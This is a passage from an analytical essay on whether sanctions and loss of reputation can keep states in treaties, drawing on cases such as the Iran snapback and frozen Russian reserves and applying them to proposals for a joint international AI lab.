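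Blandford's evidence comes from historical cases, in which it is hard to separate the effect of a breach from that of the threat behind it. The Soviet Union had a huge army in the middle of Europe, and its neighbours might have formed the same alliances even if it had never signed anything. Arming against a state also differs from refusing to deal with it, though both can protect against a state that is no longer trusted to keep its word. The distrust in these cases has spread only from one security question to another.

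### Predicting where distrust will spread

In 2002, the Bush administration broke World Trade Organization rules by raising tariffs on imported steel. Brewster objects that Guzman's theory could explain either a large loss of reputation, because the United States had shown contempt for its agreements in general, or a tiny one, because steel is a politically sensitive industry. Because the theory fits both outcomes, it cannot be proved wrong and does not help anyone predict how much a breach will damage a state's reputation.

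The evidence from treaties, alliances and experiments supports a narrower prediction, that distrust spreads mainly among the same partners, under the same leader and between agreements with similar stakes. Schmidt found that fellow members react more than outsiders when a state leaves a treaty, which fits the prediction about partners, although resentment could also explain it. Experiments by Renshon and colleagues only partly support the prediction about leaders, because more than half of the effect remained after a change of leader.

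Whether two decisions have similar stakes may matter more than whether they belong to the same field. In experiments reported in *Domestic sources of international reputation*, a leader's choices at home changed what people expected of that leader in an international crisis. The paper argues that such effects depend on how closely the costs of the domestic decision resemble those of the crisis. A recession or a war can also affect many kinds of agreements at once, so Downs and Jones expected breaches of trade and security agreements to do wider damage than breaches of environmental or human rights treaties. Schmidt later found roughly this pattern when states withdrew from agreements.

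On this account, the steel tariffs should have done the most damage among countries that exported steel to the United States, while Bush was in office. Those countries should have become warier of American promises on other goods with powerful American producers, such as textiles and farm products. NATO allies should have had no new doubts about America's promise to defend them, because the United States valued the alliance far more than free trade in steel, and trouble in its steel industry did not make that promise harder to keep. If those allies had started preparing for the United States to abandon them, that would have been good evidence that a state has only one reputation.

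## Will other states carry out the sanctions they threaten?

A direct sanction deters a state only if the state expects others to impose it. In the earlier example of a state deciding whether to leave a treaty, sanctions costing it 1 a year for ever were enough to deter it if leaving would gain it no more than 19. If the state sees only an even chance that the others will act, that limit falls to 9.5. If it also expects them to lift the sanctions after five years, the limit falls to about 2.

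### Three reasons for doubt

Sanctions hurt the countries that impose them, because a country that stops trading with another loses customers and suppliers. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, American law required sanctions on both. The sanctions cut off the government-backed credit Pakistan used to buy American wheat, and within two months Congress had exempted that credit.

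Each state would also rather let others carry out the sanctions. In the village with the combine harvester, eleven farmers remain after one has quit. Suppose each farmer who refuses to deal with the quitter loses 5, but each refusal also discourages further departures, which is worth 2 to every one of the eleven. If all of them refuse, each gains 22 and loses 5, for a net gain of 17. But a farmer who quietly goes on dealing with the quitter while the other ten refuse gains 20 and loses nothing. If they all reason this way, nobody refuses.

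Finally, punishing a state that has left doesn't undo its departure, and both sides may do better by making a deal. In September 2001, President George W. Bush lifted most of the remaining nuclear sanctions on India and Pakistan because he wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, although neither country had given up its weapons. Kletzer and Wright avoided this problem in their model of lending by giving the lender better terms during the punishment than before the default. A country that imposes a trade embargo usually doesn't get better terms by doing so.

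### Giving way or standing firm

States sometimes punish a defiant state anyway, because giving way may encourage others to defy them too. Walter (2026), in *Public opinion on foreign policy responses to non-cooperation*, calls the choice they face the accommodation dilemma. If they resist, they may lose the benefits of cooperating with the defiant state. If they accommodate it, meeting its demands with little or no penalty, they risk contagion, where other states try the same thing.

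Walter and a co-author tested this idea in 2025 on fourteen referendums, held between 1982 and 2016, in which voters rejected an international agreement or membership of an organisation. They scored each case from 1 to 3 on how much cooperation a tough response would put at risk, based on how large, broad and lasting the losses would be. They scored contagion on the same scale. It was high if the voters' demands would leave their country clearly better off, many other countries had similar grievances, and powerful politicians elsewhere were likely to copy them. It was also higher if the defiant state was weak, since stronger states could then expect at least as good a deal.

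| | Less cooperation at risk | More cooperation at risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Lower contagion risk** | Stay passive: Switzerland 1986, Norway 1994 | Accommodate: Greenland 1982, Denmark 1992, Switzerland 1992, Ireland 2001 and 2008, France 2005 |
| **Higher contagion risk** | Resist: Iceland 2010 and 2011, Netherlands 2016 | Dilemma, with resistance likely at first: Switzerland 2014, Greece 2015, United Kingdom 2016 |

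The actual responses fit the table in every case but one. In 2010, Icelanders voted against repaying Britain and the Netherlands, which had compensated the customers of a failed Icelandic bank. According to the table, the two governments should have stood firm, but they offered a lower interest rate and more time. When Icelanders rejected those terms too, the two governments took the dispute to court and lost.

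Greenland and the United Kingdom both voted to leave what is now the European Union, but they left on very different terms. Greenland kept access to the European market for fish and continued to receive aid, while the remaining members kept their fishing rights in its waters. Others were unlikely to follow its example, because it was a former colony that had joined against its will. Britain was a large country with admirers in nationalist parties across Europe, and the EU refused to let it keep the benefits of the single market without the obligations. The EU made an exception mainly for Northern Ireland, where a breakdown might have revived a civil conflict.

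Resistance from other states made Switzerland and Greece back down, but Britain, the third state in the dilemma group, still left the EU. Swiss voters had demanded limits on immigration from the EU, which would have broken a treaty on free movement. The EU could respond by using a "guillotine clause" to end a whole set of treaties with Switzerland, and in the meantime it shut the Swiss out of its new research programme and its student exchanges. Switzerland eventually exempted EU citizens from the limits. Greece accepted a bailout much like the one its voters had rejected, after the other eurozone governments threatened to force it out of the euro.

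The EU's main leverage in all three disputes was its ability to withhold benefits it controlled. Withholding them was more a loss of membership benefits than a direct sanction, and it required no help from outsiders. The results therefore suggest that a club can be tough when it has valuable benefits to withhold, but they give less reason to expect that states will impose trade embargoes or seize assets.

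The close fit also depends partly on where the table's dividing lines are drawn. Greenland and Norway are in different boxes, although both scored 1.9 for contagion and their scores for cooperation at risk were 2.0 and 1.9, respectively. All fourteen cases are European, and the researchers assigned the scores after they knew how each dispute had ended.

### Whether voters will bear the cost

An elected government can keep up a costly sanction only while enough voters put up with it. Walter, in *To Accommodate or Not*, reports experiments on about 22,000 Europeans in two surveys in 2019. At the time, the EU was negotiating with Switzerland and Britain over access to its market, and both wanted exceptions from its rules. In each survey, everyone read a short description of one of these disputes. Randomly chosen groups also read one of three warnings:

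- other members would demand exceptions too if the EU gave way
- trade would suffer if the talks failed
- both of these things

People then said whether the EU should grant no exceptions (scored 0), very few, some or many (scored 3). Those in the British survey also answered a question about withholding EU subsidies from members that violated core norms such as the rule of law.

The warning about trade did not clearly make people more willing to compromise, and the double warning made them less willing. In the Swiss case, the double warning lowered the average score by 0.10, equivalent to one person in ten moving one step towards refusal. Its effect was similar on the question about subsidies, but smaller and less certain in the British case. Walter suggests that voters may find a stand more convincing when it is costly.

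In 2026, Walter combined the Swiss and British experiments with five newer ones in Sweden, Finland and Hungary. The newer ones asked about sanctions on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine, and about Turkey's threat to keep Sweden and Finland out of NATO unless they met its demands over Kurdish groups. This time, a warning about the harm resisting could do did make people more willing to give way. People who also read a warning about contagion held roughly the same views as those who read no warning. The contagion warning alone changed little, perhaps because people already had that risk in mind.

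These later results hold only among people who thought the other state was behaving badly and who wanted to avoid the consequences described. These people made up about three-quarters of respondents on average, but only 40 per cent in the Hungarian survey on Russia, where most people did not hold Russia mainly responsible for the war. Among all respondents, the warnings had no clear effect. A government has to win over the whole electorate, so it would be rash to conclude that it can persuade voters to accept the cost.

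Support for sanctions may also be weaker among people who are paying higher energy prices than among people who have only read a sentence about them. Walter cites research showing that the rise in energy prices after the sanctions on Russia significantly reduced support for those sanctions in Germany and Poland. The cost of refusing exceptions can also differ widely between countries. Relative to the size of its economy, Ireland trades about seven times as much with Britain as Italy does, and people in countries with more at stake were more willing to grant exceptions. Governments that agree on the principle may therefore disagree on how long to hold out.

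### Nearly four years to act against North Korea

North Korea announced on 10 January 2003 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed that only one day of that period remained, because it had given notice in 1993 and suspended it a day before the withdrawal was due to take effect.

The International Atomic Energy Agency referred the matter to the UN Security Council in February. The Council discussed it in April but took no action because China opposed sanctions. It first imposed sanctions on 14 October 2006, three years and nine months after North Korea's exit, in response to the country's first nuclear test five days earlier.

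Such a delay weakens a threat even if everyone is sure the sanction will come. A sanction that starts 3.75 years late loses just over a sixth of its weight for a government with an annual discount factor of 0.95, and more than half for one with a discount factor of 0.8.

The UN Security Council's 2006 sanctions on North Korea cost other countries little. They banned sales of heavy weapons, missile and nuclear technology, and luxury goods. The Council did not ban North Korea's main exports, including coal, iron ore, seafood and textiles, until 2016 and 2017, after several more nuclear tests. China then bore most of the cost to outsiders, since it accounted for about nine-tenths of North Korea's trade and feared that its neighbour might collapse.

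In its 2006 resolution, the Council demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal from the treaty. North Korea refused and carried out five more nuclear tests by 2017. The later, harsher sanctions seem to have had some effect, because North Korea offered at a 2019 summit in Hanoi to close its main nuclear complex if the United States supported lifting most of them. The talks failed, and North Korea kept its weapons.

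Enforcement then weakened as Russia, which had voted for all of these sanctions, found North Korea useful. In March 2024, while its army was firing North Korean shells in Ukraine, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

### A procedure that no veto could stop

In 2015, Iran agreed with six powers and the EU to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. New UN sanctions normally need nine of the Security Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The negotiators foresaw that Russia or China might protect Iran if it cheated, so they created a procedure, called snapback, that would restore the old UN sanctions by default. Any party to the deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep it. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent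 member could veto that decision.

Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025 to restore UN sanctions on Iran. On 19 September, only four members of the Security Council voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month.

Snapback solved much of the problem of states making a deal after a violation, because once the procedure started, delay or disagreement would bring the sanctions back. But someone still had to start it. Iran had openly exceeded the limits on its uranium since 2019, and the three governments had held back for years, partly in the hope of saving the agreement. They acted about seven weeks before their right to do so expired.

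The three governments had little to lose economically, because American sanctions had already driven most European companies out of Iran after 2018. China had more at stake, since it bought most of Iran's exported oil. Both China and Russia refused to recognise the restored sanctions. Even if a procedure agreed in advance settles whether sanctions are in force, a reluctant government can still refuse to inspect cargoes or turn away tankers.

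The threat of snapback may have led Iran to make a small concession. On 9 September, it agreed with the International Atomic Energy Agency on how inspections could resume, but it abandoned the agreement after the sanctions returned. Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June had also changed what it was willing to do, so the effect of the threat is hard to separate from that of the strikes.

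### Freezing Russia's reserves

Western governments announced a freeze on the Russian central bank's reserves within four days of the invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Russia's reserves equalled close to 30 per cent of its annual output, and roughly half were in countries that joined the freeze. The defaulter in Bulow and Rogoff's proof relies on this kind of saving abroad.

Freezing assets can be cheap for the countries that do it. Most of the Russian reserves frozen in Europe are at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments. Euroclear invests the cash that builds up as Russia's bonds mature. As of its October results, it had earned 3.6 billion euros on Russian assets in 2026, according to Коммерсантъ's *Euroclear в 2026 году получил доход €3,6 млрд от замороженных активов России* (2026). Since 2024, the EU has used most of the profits to help Ukraine.

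Even so, the freeze hurt the countries that imposed it. *On wars, sanctions, and sovereign default* (Bianchi and Sosa-Padilla, 2024) models it as a game between a creditor country and a debtor. Tighter restrictions on the debtor's reserves hurt the debtor more, but may also make it default on bonds held by the creditor country's investors. The United States at first let Russia use frozen reserves to pay bondholders, then stopped, and in June 2022 Russia defaulted. In the version of the model that accounts for these events, the United States is willing to give up 50 cents of its own consumption for every dollar of damage to Russia.

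On that figure, the United States would impose a sanction that cost it $30 for every $100 of damage it did, but not one that cost it $60. The figure is inferred from how one government treated one country during a major war, and it does not measure what Americans actually paid. Americans would probably sacrifice much less to punish a state that had lawfully left a treaty.

The model also does not explain why the restrictions tightened in stages. Mihalache (2024) argues in *Comment on “On Wars, Sanctions, and Sovereign Default”* that private information could explain this. For example, a government that does not know how much pressure the other side can stand might start with mild restrictions and see what effect they have.

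Over time, governments that expect such freezes may also keep less of their savings in dollars, and the United States would then lose some of the advantage of issuing a currency that others want to hold. Bianchi and Sosa-Padilla (2023), in *International Sanctions and Dollar Dominance*, find that this generally leaves all countries worse off. A country that uses its banks to punish others may thus damage its own reputation as a safe place to keep money.

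At the end of September 2026, more than four years after Russia invaded Ukraine, Euroclear still held 204 billion euros of Russian assets frozen under sanctions, according to РИА Новости's *Euroclear на конец сентября хранил 204 миллиарда евро российских активов* (2026). The freeze has no end date, and that month the Russian central bank challenged the EU regulation that stops it from recovering about 200 billion euros, as Sputnik's *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026) reports.

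Using the frozen assets has proved much harder than freezing them, largely because the risk is concentrated in one country. The EU's members share the benefit of helping Ukraine, but they have found it hard to share this risk. Belgium feared that it would be liable if a court later ordered the money's return, and in December 2025 its objections helped persuade EU leaders to borrow 90 billion euros for Ukraine on the markets instead of raising a loan against the Russian assets. Ministers revived the idea in a letter the following August and accepted that no member should bear undue financial risk, according to Blackburn's *EU foreign ministers renew prospect of Russian asset seizure* (2026). In November, Euroclear's chief executive warned that handing over the assets could bankrupt the company, since they make up more than 80 per cent of its balance sheet, according to Москва 24's *Глава Euroclear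 Урбен предупредила о риске банкротства из-за передачи активов РФ* (2026).

Russia fought on for years after the freeze, though it may have had less money to fight with. The threat of a freeze could have deterred the invasion only if Russia had believed it beforehand. Until the day it attacked, Russia kept hundreds of billions of dollars within reach of Western governments, which suggests that it did not expect to lose the money.

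### Great powers are seldom targets

The Security Council has never imposed sanctions on one of its five permanent members, because each can veto them. Russia is the main recent case of a great power facing severe sanctions from a large coalition. That coalition formed only after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and even then China and India kept buying Russian oil.

The nuclear deal with Iran allows a direct comparison because both the United States and Iran stopped keeping their commitments under it. The United States left in May 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. No government imposed sanctions on the United States for leaving. The EU told its companies to disregard the renewed American sanctions on Iran, but most large companies obeyed the sanctions to protect their business in America. Iran began to exceed the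 limits a year after the American exit, and it faced the return of UN sanctions.

Walter and her co-author on the referendum study expect other states to give way to many of the demands of President Trump's second administration, because resisting would put trade and NATO's protection at risk. They also score a powerful state's defiance as less likely to encourage others to defy, since weaker states can't count on the same treatment. Both considerations would favour giving way to a great power. But von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found in earlier work that when a leading member leaves an organisation, other members become more likely to leave in the following year. Governments that let a great power go unpunished may therefore be underestimating how many others will follow it.

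## What do proposals for a joint AI lab say about leaving?

Private companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable AI systems. No group of governments yet runs a lab that builds them, so no state has left one. The only guide to what a departing state would face is a handful of proposals, and most of them cover how a lab would start in more detail than how a member could leave.

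### The nearest official steps

On 2 December 2026, seven European countries launched the European Future AI Lab (EFAI) in Paris to make Europe less dependent on American and Chinese providers. The French announcement, Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), presents it as a public-private venture in "sovereign" AI research. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), the non-profit lab will combine publicly provided computing time with 800 million euros in private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at more than 1 billion euros and the expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

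EFAI is much smaller than the labs in the proposals. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) estimated that training the largest models would take cumulative investments of hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. EFAI's private partners have promised an average of 160 million euros a year. Leaving EFAI would not cut a country off from advanced AI, because it could still buy access to the leading models from the companies that make them, as European countries do now.

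China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would govern AI rather than operate as a lab. It was not yet operating in June 2026, when *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) compared it with existing institutions. Western bodies require members to share common values, so joining one signals political affinity, whereas China's design would admit a state whatever its political model. Other governments would probably learn more about a state if it left a body built on shared values than if it left one without that requirement.

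Other steps are purely diplomatic. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated 10 November, says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier AI alone. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November, President Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

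### What a leaver could take with it

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes merging a leading lab from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would put their AI investment into the joint lab to keep it the best in the world. The lab would train one base model and adapt a version for each country, and the two countries would split the computing power for running them about equally. Neither country could then gain a decisive lead.

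Goldstein and Salib set no terms for leaving. Under their plan, a departing country would already have the latest model, its share of the computing power, and researchers who had worked beside the other country's best. Goldstein and Salib count the spread of ideas between the two sides as an advantage. The leaver would lose a membership benefit, access to the joint lab's next model. But the lab would have only two members, so one exit would end it, and the leaver would not have to compete with it.

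The most detailed plan is designed to stop a departing member from taking the AI model with it. The philosopher William MacAskill calls it "Intelsat for AGI" in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Intelsat was an organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own a global satellite network. MacAskill describes the plan as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

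The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. It would encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, and give each founder a part. Two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, would have to agree to unlock the weights. A founder that left would have a part it could not use, while the other eight could still agree to unlock the model. It would lose a benefit of membership without anyone having to organise a punishment or keep it up for years.

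Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States, and MacAskill's main worry is that the United States might seize them once AGI exists. The plan therefore also includes kill switches that the leaders of every founding member could use. A kill switch would disable only the project's own equipment, so using it would be closer to withdrawing a membership benefit than to imposing a direct sanction. But as with a sanction, somebody has to decide to use it, and the remaining members could lose up to half of their computing power.

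MacAskill proposes splitting the weights only if it is technically feasible. The plain-English draft treaty attached to the plan includes neither the split weights nor the kill switches. These measures would protect only the model and the machines, and a departing state's engineers would still take home what they had learned.

*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), a design paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, models the governance and running of a joint lab on laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs. It discusses how to stop sensitive information from leaking and how the lab should respond if advanced AI threatens global security. These laboratories are a useful precedent for keeping dangerous things inside a building, but they usually belong to one country, so they offer little guidance on what to do when a co-owner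 leaves with knowledge its scientists already have.

### What the others would withhold

In MacAskill's plan, what a country outside the project loses depends on what it does. A country counts as "in good standing" if it has verifiably not tried to train a model using more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations without the project's permission, and has not attacked any member. The project would cut other countries off from all AI-related trade. If these rules apply to former members, the terms for a leaver would be as follows:

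| Benefit | Leaver that stays in good standing | Leaver that builds its own frontier AI | Kind of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in the project | Loses them | Loses them | Loss of membership benefits |
| Right to buy the most advanced chips | Loses it | Loses it | Loss of membership benefits, though members must enforce it |
| Profits set aside for countries in good standing | Receives a share | Receives nothing | Loss of benefits under the arrangement |
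| Trade in AI products | Keeps it | Loses it | Direct sanction |
| Promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty | Keeps it | Loses it | Direct sanction if members then do so |

The plan does not settle whether a country that left would keep the shares it had paid for. Companies and individuals can own shares without having a vote, so a former member might be allowed to do the same. If former members had to forfeit their shares, a country that had invested heavily would have much more to lose by leaving.

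If AI can do almost any paid work, most goods and services will involve it, and the ban on AI-related trade would come close to a full embargo. The ban would also become more expensive for the members, whose companies would lose their customers in the embargoed state.

Chips are harder to classify. Many countries can now buy advanced chips on the open market, so if members sell them only to one another, they turn ordinary trade into a membership benefit. Belfield's plan for a frontier AI project led by the United States and its allies uses access to chips as a key incentive to take part. Belfield also proposes an agreement under which states could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified how they regulate frontier AI. Members may have reason to refuse sales to a state that leaves even if they don't want to punish it, since it would need the chips to build dangerous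 AI. But chipmakers would lose sales and might press their governments to make exceptions.

A state might also leave the lab but still be bound by rules about what it can build at home. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, an earlier discussion paper from the same Canadian centre, suggests a treaty that sorts AI by risk. States would regulate and license higher-risk systems to common standards, develop very high-risk systems only in an international joint lab, and ban extremely risky ones until sufficient safety measures exist. A state that left the lab but stayed in the treaty could not develop very high-risk systems at all. If it could leave the treaty too, it could build them alone. The terms for leaving the treaty would therefore matter more than those for leaving the lab.

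### Who would decide to enforce the rules

Under MacAskill's draft treaty, enforcement requires two-thirds of the votes, and votes are proportional to shares. The United States would have 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Countries in good standing would have 10 per cent, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent. All the other shareholders together would have at most 48 per cent, so the project could not enforce its rules against the United States without American consent. The nine founders together would have 67 per cent, just enough to act against anyone else.

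The United States could hold an even larger share of the votes, because companies can buy shares but cannot vote. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and those shares were not counted, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5 per cent, and could decide on enforcement by itself. MacAskill's main proposal guards against this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions, but the draft treaty omits that requirement.

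The other founders could still act outside the project. MacAskill lists threats that might persuade the United States to join. Countries essential to making chips could refuse to supply it, or supply China instead. Others could close their markets to American AI, forbid their citizens to work on it, or threaten to attack data centres. Governments could use the same direct sanctions against an American exit without a vote in the project, though MacAskill doesn't discuss that use.

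The draft treaty has no withdrawal clause, so under the Vienna Convention a member could leave without the others' consent only by showing that the treaty implied a right to leave. A departing state might argue that the treaty is only an interim arrangement, which members must replace within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The others could reply that members should keep a temporary commitment until it ends.

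The original Intelsat also began with interim agreements. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and that the permanent agreements of 1973 capped its share at 40 per cent. The permanent agreements also introduced a procedure for setting up separate satellite systems, which the interim agreements had not allowed. Intelsat then faced competition from domestic systems in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s, so countries could come to depend on it less without leaving. A member of an AI lab could likewise keep its seat while moving its best researchers to a national project. MacAskill's limit on outside training is meant to prevent this.

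### Notice periods in treaties to limit AI

Two papers on agreements to restrict AI include withdrawal clauses, though the agreements would not create a joint lab. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of the limit in MacAskill's plan.

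A state could withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. It would have to give twelve months' notice and spend that time making itself unable to build dangerous AI. This would include handing over or permanently disabling its equipment for making advanced chips and every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about half a million dollars in 2025. The state could therefore lose chips it owned before it joined, as well as the benefits of membership. Scher and colleagues say these measures go beyond the withdrawal terms they readily found in earlier treaties.

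A state that had left could also still face "protective actions" if credible evidence showed it was trying to build superintelligence. These include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, governments should first try measures such as trade restrictions, limits on assets, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Scher and colleagues cite the UN sanctions on North Korea as a precedent for acting against a state that has already left a treaty.

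Protective actions are direct sanctions, but they respond to what a state builds after leaving and must stop once the threat has gone. A state that left and built nothing dangerous would not face them. Any member could act without prior approval from the treaty's governing council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. The council would review the action afterwards. The other members would promise not to retaliate. This prevents the council from vetoing action in advance, but it is unclear whether any country would be prepared to strike a great power.

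The draft also gives no sure way to make a departing great power surrender its chips. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's chip clusters, or members could put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them. Another option is chips with licences that several countries must keep renewing for the chips to work. The penalty would then take effect unless others acted to prevent it, as in the snapback procedure for Iran.

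Finke recommends only four months' notice, shorter than in most of the 86 international agreements in a study that the paper cites, because a country outside the agreement might obtain enough chips to catch up, and members would need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. The year in Scher and colleagues' draft gives members time to disarm a country that is leaving.

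Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Finke points to disputed uses of such clauses in nuclear treaties and to the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which no party could end until it had run for about 14 years. Finke does not say what members should do about a withdrawal they regard as illegitimate.

A joint lab could also help end a treaty that limits AI. Finke notes that Scher and colleagues make a globally monitored AI project one of the conditions for ending their agreement. Finke warns that if the condition required a particular state to join, that state would have considerable influence over whether the limits stayed in force. It could hold up the project by refusing to join, and perhaps later by threatening to leave.

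### What Finke's claim about reputation covers

Finke thinks reputation would be the main thing holding great powers to a treaty because Finke assumes that signatories would not hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure. In a more favourable case, they would hold such keys and could stop the infrastructure from being used by withholding them. Finke does not estimate how much a loss of reputation would harm a great power.

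The claim is also about violating an agreement. A government that gives four months' notice and leaves under the withdrawal clause has not broken its word, so it might avoid the damage to its reputation that Finke has in mind. That damage would be more likely if other governments rejected its claim that extraordinary events had occurred. MacAskill's draft has no withdrawal clause, so even an openly announced exit could look like a breach, and other governments would have more reason to distrust the leaver.

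MacAskill uses "good standing" to mean a legal status, which is distinct from reputation. A two-thirds vote decides whether a non-member has it. Other governments might distrust a country that has kept this status, or trust one that has lost it because of a political quarrel. The votes could still affect reputations if governments could rely on them to learn which countries had exceeded the training limit. But the United States, with 52 per cent of the votes, could block any such finding against a friendly country.

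## Could loss of reputation keep a state in a joint AI lab?

Finke expects reputation to be the main reason great powers keep to an AI treaty, whereas Bulow and Rogoff proved that a reputation for repayment cannot by itself support any lending. Their theorem is about loans to small countries, so it applies to a joint lab only by analogy, not as a proof, and there is no past lab to test it on. But most of the reasoning still applies to a joint lab.

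### What a leaver can supply for itself

In Bulow and Rogoff's model, a country that defaults can do without lenders by paying into its own fund what it used to pay them. A member of a joint lab contributes money, engineers and chips, and can use the lab's models in return. If it leaves, it can put the same resources into a national lab, which starts with whatever know-how, staff, chips or model weights the country has kept. If the national lab does the same job for the same money, the country loses nothing by being excluded from the joint lab.

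The threat of exclusion gives a state some reason to keep its commitments if a national lab would be worse or more expensive than the joint one. Bulow and Rogoff's reasoning about banks that are expensive to replace implies that an excluded member loses at most what it would have to spend to replace the lab. It may lose less, since a country that finds a replacement too expensive can go without one.

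Suppose the lab is worth 10 a year more to each member than the member pays in. The table shows what three invented members would lose if they left, with a discount factor of 0.95:

| Member | Extra yearly cost of an equally good lab of its own | Yearly loss from exclusion | Largest gain from leaving that this deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading state with its own labs | 1 | 1 | 19 |
| Middling state with some talent and chips | 6 | 6 | 114 |
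| Small state with neither | 200 | 10 (it goes without) | 190 |

A country that leaves the joint lab loses the benefits of membership. It also suffers a reputational penalty if other governments refuse to start a new lab with it because of how it left. A good national lab limits both losses, since it replaces the joint lab the country left and any later one it is not invited to join.

The limit applies only to distrust within AI. Kehoe and Cole's argument about spillover would apply if trading partners or allies also began to doubt the word of a state that left the lab. Schmidt estimates that after an ordinary treaty exit, fellow members join 7.9 per cent fewer of the departing state's treaties. That suggests a modest effect, but leaving an AI lab might alarm trading partners and allies far more.

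A state that left with the lab's AI model would be in a weaker position than one that left with savings, because a model goes out of date while a bank deposit earns interest. The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. At that rate, a stolen copy of the lab's latest model would be no better than a free one after four months. The engineers' know-how would stay useful for longer, because they could use it to train the next model.

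It also matters where a departing state keeps its resources. Russia lost access to reserves that it held in the West, and a state that left the lab could likewise lose access to chips in another member's data centre, though its chips and engineers at home would be much safer.

### Leading states and dependent ones

The United States comes closest to the first row of the table. According to Brookings, an American think tank, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend 650 billion dollars in 2026. In his plan for Forethought, MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade if present trends continue. He gives sharing that cost as one reason for the United States to join. With 52 per cent of the shares, the country would pay 520 billion dollars and the other shareholders 480 billion.

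If the United States left, it would have to raise the other 480 billion itself or train a smaller model. Its loss would be smaller than this suggests, because it would also own the whole result. The four companies also spend on much besides training, including data centres that serve customers, but their spending shows that Americans can already raise sums this large without foreign governments.

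China could probably replace a joint lab too, though with more difficulty. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American developers and dozens of strong Chinese ones. A joint venture that absorbed one Chinese company, as Goldstein and Salib propose, would leave the others for China to fall back on. But Brookings notes that Chinese labs are held back by a shortage of computing power, which is partly due to American export controls. Alibaba, one of the largest, plans to invest just over $53 billion over three years.

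New Zealand, one of the founding members in MacAskill's plan, could not afford to build a frontier lab. If it only wanted good AI for its hospitals and businesses, it could use open-weight models and be about four months behind the frontier, so it would lose little by leaving. But that depends on somebody continuing to release such models, and MacAskill's plan would ban frontier training outside the project. If the ban worked, a small country that left could fall further behind every year.

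A small member that left also could not replace its vote. MacAskill warns that countries outside the project would have little control over AGI and might at worst lose all power over their own affairs. A small member therefore has strong reasons to stay, and little to gain by working alone, even if nobody would distrust it for leaving.

Reputation matters most to countries in between, which could build a respectable lab but would miss their partners' money, chips and researchers. Exclusion would deter the middling state in the table from leaving if it stood to gain up to 114. If it expected to gain 130, losing another 1 a year because trading partners distrusted it would be enough to keep it in the joint lab, since that raises the limit to 133.

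### When others' trust may stop mattering

The comparison so far assumes that a state will always need something from the others. A state far enough ahead in AI might be able to design its own weapons, run its own economy and ignore everybody else. Let p be the chance each year that a state gains such a lead and stops caring whether others will cooperate with it.

The yearly loss L then counts only for as long as this has not happened. The chance that it has not happened is 1 − p after one year, (1 − p)² after two years, and so on. The value today of all the future losses becomes

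S = d(1 − p)L + d²(1 − p)²L + d³(1 − p)³L + …

This is the earlier series with d(1 − p) in place of d, so the state stays if

**G ≤ d(1 − p)L/(1 − d(1 − p))**

With L = 10, d = 0.95 and p = 0.5, d(1 − p) is 0.475, so the largest gain that the loss can outweigh is 4.75/0.525, or about 9, compared with 190 without p. The arithmetic is the same in Cole and colleagues' model, where unstable governments give little weight to the future because they expect to lose office.

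| Yearly chance p | Average wait for such a lead | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 190 |
| 0.02 | 50 years | 135 |
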